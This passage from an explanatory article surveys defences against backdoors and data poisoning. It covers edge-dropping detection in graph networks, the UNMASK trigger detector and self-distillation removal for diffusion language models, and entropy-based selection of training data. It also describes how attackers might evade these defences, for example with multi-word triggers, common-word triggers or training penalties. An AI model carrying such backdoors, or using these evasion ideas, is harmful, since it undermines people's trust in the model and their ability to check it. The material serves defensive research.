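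The table shows attack success rate and clean accuracy, in that order, for the attack that was hardest for the other defences to stop. The middle column is randomised smoothing, which also deletes edges at random but then takes a vote.

| Dataset | No defence | Random dropping and a vote | Random dropping to find the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7% / 83.3% | 51.3% / 69.6% | 0.0% / 85.2% |
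| Citeseer | 100% / 74.1% | 50.3% / 71.1% | 0.3% / 73.8% |
| PubMed | 98.6% / 85.2% | 48.8% / 85.4% | 0.0% / 84.6% |
| Physics | 100% / 95.6% | 48.2% / 95.3% | 0.2% / 95.8% |
| Flickr | 90.8% / 44.9% | 27.9% / 42.2% | 0.0% / 43.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.6% / 65.7% | 41.2% / 58.4% | 0.0% / 65.2% |

Random dropping gave very different results depending on how the defender used it. Voting about halved ASR and sometimes reduced accuracy a lot, while measuring brought ASR close to zero with almost no loss of accuracy. On OGB-arxiv, the largest of these networks, the measuring method found about 511 of the 565 poisoned nodes and wrongly flagged about 33 clean ones.

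Much of the reduction in ASR came from the training step. With only two copies and 10% of edges dropped, the method found just 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, close to the 19% expected if each trigger is attached by a single edge. Deleting those nodes and training normally left ASR at around 80%. Training against them lowered it to 1.86%, even though more than 460 poisoned nodes were still in the graph. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method finds the most effective triggers first, and that a model trained to resist these also resists weaker ones.

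### Finding the trigger in a prompt

Words don't average out as neighbours do, and removing a few can turn a clear question into a different one, so a clean prompt may look as unstable as a triggered one. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that write by filling in blanks, such as LLaDA, where deleting prompt tokens at random had failed to stop a backdoor. One of the methods they adapted for comparison masks 30% of the prompt's tokens at random, 50 times, and measures how much the model's predictions shift on average. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts, it caught at most 13% of triggered prompts on seven of the eight models with one type of backdoor, and 49% on the eighth.

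Their own method, UNMASK, blanks out one token at a time instead. It gives each token two scores.

The first is influence. With the answer entirely blank, the model predicts a word for each of 128 positions, once with the full prompt and once with the token masked. UNMASK calculates the KL divergence between the two predictions at each position and averages the five largest values, because averaging all 128 would hide a trigger that changes only a few words.

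Influence alone is a poor guide, because the subject of a question also has a strong influence on the answer. In one of the test settings, it did no better than chance. The second score, independence, measures how badly the token fits its surroundings:

independence = m / (m + c)

Here c is the probability that the model gives to the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. Suppose a customer asks, "Which bulb fits this lamp?" The other words make "lamp" much more likely, say c = 0.2 against m = 0.001, so its independence is about 0.005. If "quillon" appears in the same question, the other words make it no more likely than before, and its independence is at least 0.5. (The probabilities are invented.)

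UNMASK multiplies the two scores for each token. It uses the highest product to decide whether to flag the prompt, and treats the token with that product as the suspected trigger. The check runs on all the masked versions at once and took less than a second per prompt, while writing a full answer took at least five times as long.

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models. Eight were released models whose trigger was "sudo" at the start of the prompt. They made the other 32 with Cao and colleagues' method, using an emoji and rare words such as "kerfuffle" as triggers. With 5% of clean prompts wrongly flagged, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts, against 54.8% for the best of the seven methods they adapted for comparison. It also picked out the right token in over 99% of triggered prompts.

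### Removing the backdoor once the trigger is known

The shop could delete the suspected trigger from each prompt. Wang and colleagues went further and used the suspected trigger to remove the backdoor from the model through self-distillation. A backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger, so it can serve as its own teacher.

They made two copies of the backdoored model. The teacher stays fixed and reads a clean prompt. The student reads the same prompt twice, once as it is and once with the trigger inserted. Training adjusts the student to make both of its predictions match the teacher's:

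L = Σ KL(teacher, clean prompt ‖ student, triggered prompt) + Σ KL(teacher, clean prompt ‖ student, clean prompt)

The sums run over the positions in the answer. The first term trains the student to ignore the trigger, and the second preserves its ordinary behaviour. The method needs only ordinary prompts, without correct answers or a clean model. Wang and colleagues used 512 prompts and 600 training steps, and changed only a small set of added parameters.

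The mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%. Mean clean utility, which another language model graded from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56. The backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests were the most persistent, with an ASR of 4% or 5% afterwards. Utility fell further, from 3.76 to 3.38, in one model with a backdoor that inserted the attacker's content.

UNMASK searches prompts rather than models, so the defender can't find the trigger until someone sends a prompt that contains it. The shop could run a backdoored model for months without learning about "quillon". UNMASK also needs a model that can predict a blank in the middle of a text, which the usual left-to-right chat models don't do directly.

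*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) instead looks for trigger words during training. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method finds tokens whose embeddings have changed unusually during training and resets those embeddings. It is better suited to triggers that are rare words than to those that are styles or sentence structures.

### Dropping the examples that a model learns too quickly

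A developer can also choose which whole training examples to drop. Zhao and Wressnegger's selection method, mentioned earlier, relies on a model becoming confident about poisoned images sooner than about clean ones. To learn a backdoor, the model only has to connect one pattern with one label, and thousands of poisoned images may show that same connection, whereas recognising cats requires learning many different shapes, poses and colours.

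They measure how unsure the model is by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

With ten classes, entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one class and about 2.3 if it assigns equal probability to all ten. After each pass over the data, they rescale the images' entropies so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An image's cumulative entropy is the average of its rescaled values over 40 passes. A single pass is unreliable because, by late in training, most clean images have low entropy too. In their tests, filtering by the scores from a single pass often left a lot of poison in the data, and which passes failed in this way was largely a matter of chance.

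Some backdoors take longer to learn, so the method also widens the gap between clean and poisoned images. After each normal pass, it briefly trains the model on the images the model is least sure about, using vague labels. A photograph of a cat, for example, is labelled 19% cat and 9% for each of the other nine classes. This keeps the model unsure about hard clean images while it stays confident about the poisoned ones. The method then keeps the images with the highest cumulative entropy and trains a new model on those alone.

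Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 2,500 poisoned images out of 50,000. Without a defence, all eight had an ASR of at least 95%. The method kept between 54% and 58% of the images. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, and the last one shows what a random subset of the same size would contain on average.

| Trigger | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, chosen subset | ASR, chosen subset | Poisoned images in chosen subset | In a random subset |
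|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 94.5% | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0 | 1,363 |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 94.5% | 94.6% | 0.8% | 0 | 1,346 |
| Clean-label attack | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0.9% | 0 | 1,363 |
| Generated pattern that varies by image | 94.5% | 94.3% | 1.2% | 3 | 1,373 |
| Slight warping | 94.0% | 94.1% | 0.9% | 58 | 1,446 |
| Invisible pattern that varies by image | 94.5% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 0 | 1,351 |
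| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 94.7% | 94.1% | 3.0% | 52 | 1,372 |
| Blended picture, adapted to evade defences | 94.0% | 94.4% | 5.7% | 151 | 1,401 |

A random subset would still be 5% poisoned, and would contain far more than the 432 poisoned images that gave an ASR of about 89% in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. The chosen subset also avoids the accuracy loss of about 2 points that randomly halving CIFAR-10 usually causes, because most of the clean images it drops are easy for the model.

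The method does little harm when the data is not poisoned. Accuracy rose by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.2 on traffic signs and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Total training time was 0.75 to 1.25 times the usual amount. One of the older defences in the comparison lowered accuracy on unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet from 62% to 37%.

The choice of score matters greatly. EL2N, which favours the images a model gets most wrong, kept the ASR to 2% to 6% against the blended picture but failed against warping. A method that picks images to cover the whole dataset evenly tended to include poison, because the poisoned images are part of that dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger also set no quota for each class, since a quota could force them to keep more images from the attacker's class.

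### An attacker who expects the search

Dropping by score, unlike dropping at random, gives an attacker a rule to try to evade. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of hiding a trigger from UNMASK.

They first used phrases of two or three words as triggers. When UNMASK masks one word, the others remain and may still activate the backdoor. It still caught every triggered prompt in 8 of the 12 combinations of phrase and backdoor. The lowest detection rate was 61%, for "beautiful butterfly gone" in a backdoor that inserts the attacker's content. Next they used common words, one of which appeared in 23% of ordinary coding requests. UNMASK caught all of these triggers because it scores how well a word fits its prompt, not how rare it is in general. Both experiments tested detection, not removal.

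The third attacker trained the model with a penalty on the shift in predictions that UNMASK measures. This also weakened the backdoor, and ASR fell from 82% to 6% at the weakest penalty for which Wang and colleagues report ASR. But they tried this on only one backdoor in one model. They also mention a weaker penalty that cut the trigger's influence from 4.44 to 0.11, but they don't give the ASR, so an attacker might find a setting at which the backdoor is hard to detect and still works some of the time.

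Wang and colleagues also give an example that shows a gap in the theory. Suppose an answer has two words, each equally likely to be A or B, and the trigger affects only whether the second word tends to match the first. Each word on its own is still equally likely to be A or B, so the influence score is zero, even though the trigger changes which two-word answers are likely. They did not train such a backdoor, and it may be hard to build.

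An attacker trying to evade cumulative entropy would want the model to learn the poison slowly. The adapted attack in the last row of the table left the most poison behind, and Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that their defence against it is not yet good enough. Zhu and colleagues strengthen an attack by picking images on which the backdoor is hard to learn, which might have a similar effect. Zhao and Wressnegger also say that their method has no theoretical foundation, so new attacks may not leave the same trace.

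All these methods assume something about the trigger. PatchDrop needs a second test, with the opposite rule, for triggers that cover the whole image. UNMASK looks for a single suspicious token, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on words, short phrases and an emoji. UNMASK would probably miss a trigger such as a Biblical style, which doesn't depend on any one token.

### Genuine data that looks like poison

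False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 questions and ten of them contain "quillon". A test that flags 5% of clean prompts would flag about 500 harmless questions along with the ten. UNMASK flagged 5.2% to 7.6% on unpoisoned models. The shop would notice a word that UNMASK picked out ten times, but it would also notice the name of an obscure product, which strongly influences the answer and may not fit the words around it. If the shop mistook that name for a trigger and used self-distillation, it would train the model to answer as if the customer had never mentioned the product.

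Filtering by cumulative entropy has the opposite problem. It tends to drop easy clean examples and keep rare ones, because the model's predictions on rare ones are uncertain. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where easy images resemble many others. But the shop may have 100 pairs in which a question about returns always gets the same reply, with a link to the returns form. The model can learn this shortcut as easily as the attacker's. Randomly dropping half the data would leave about 50 of those pairs, probably enough to learn the reply, while a cut based on how quickly the model learns them could remove all 100.
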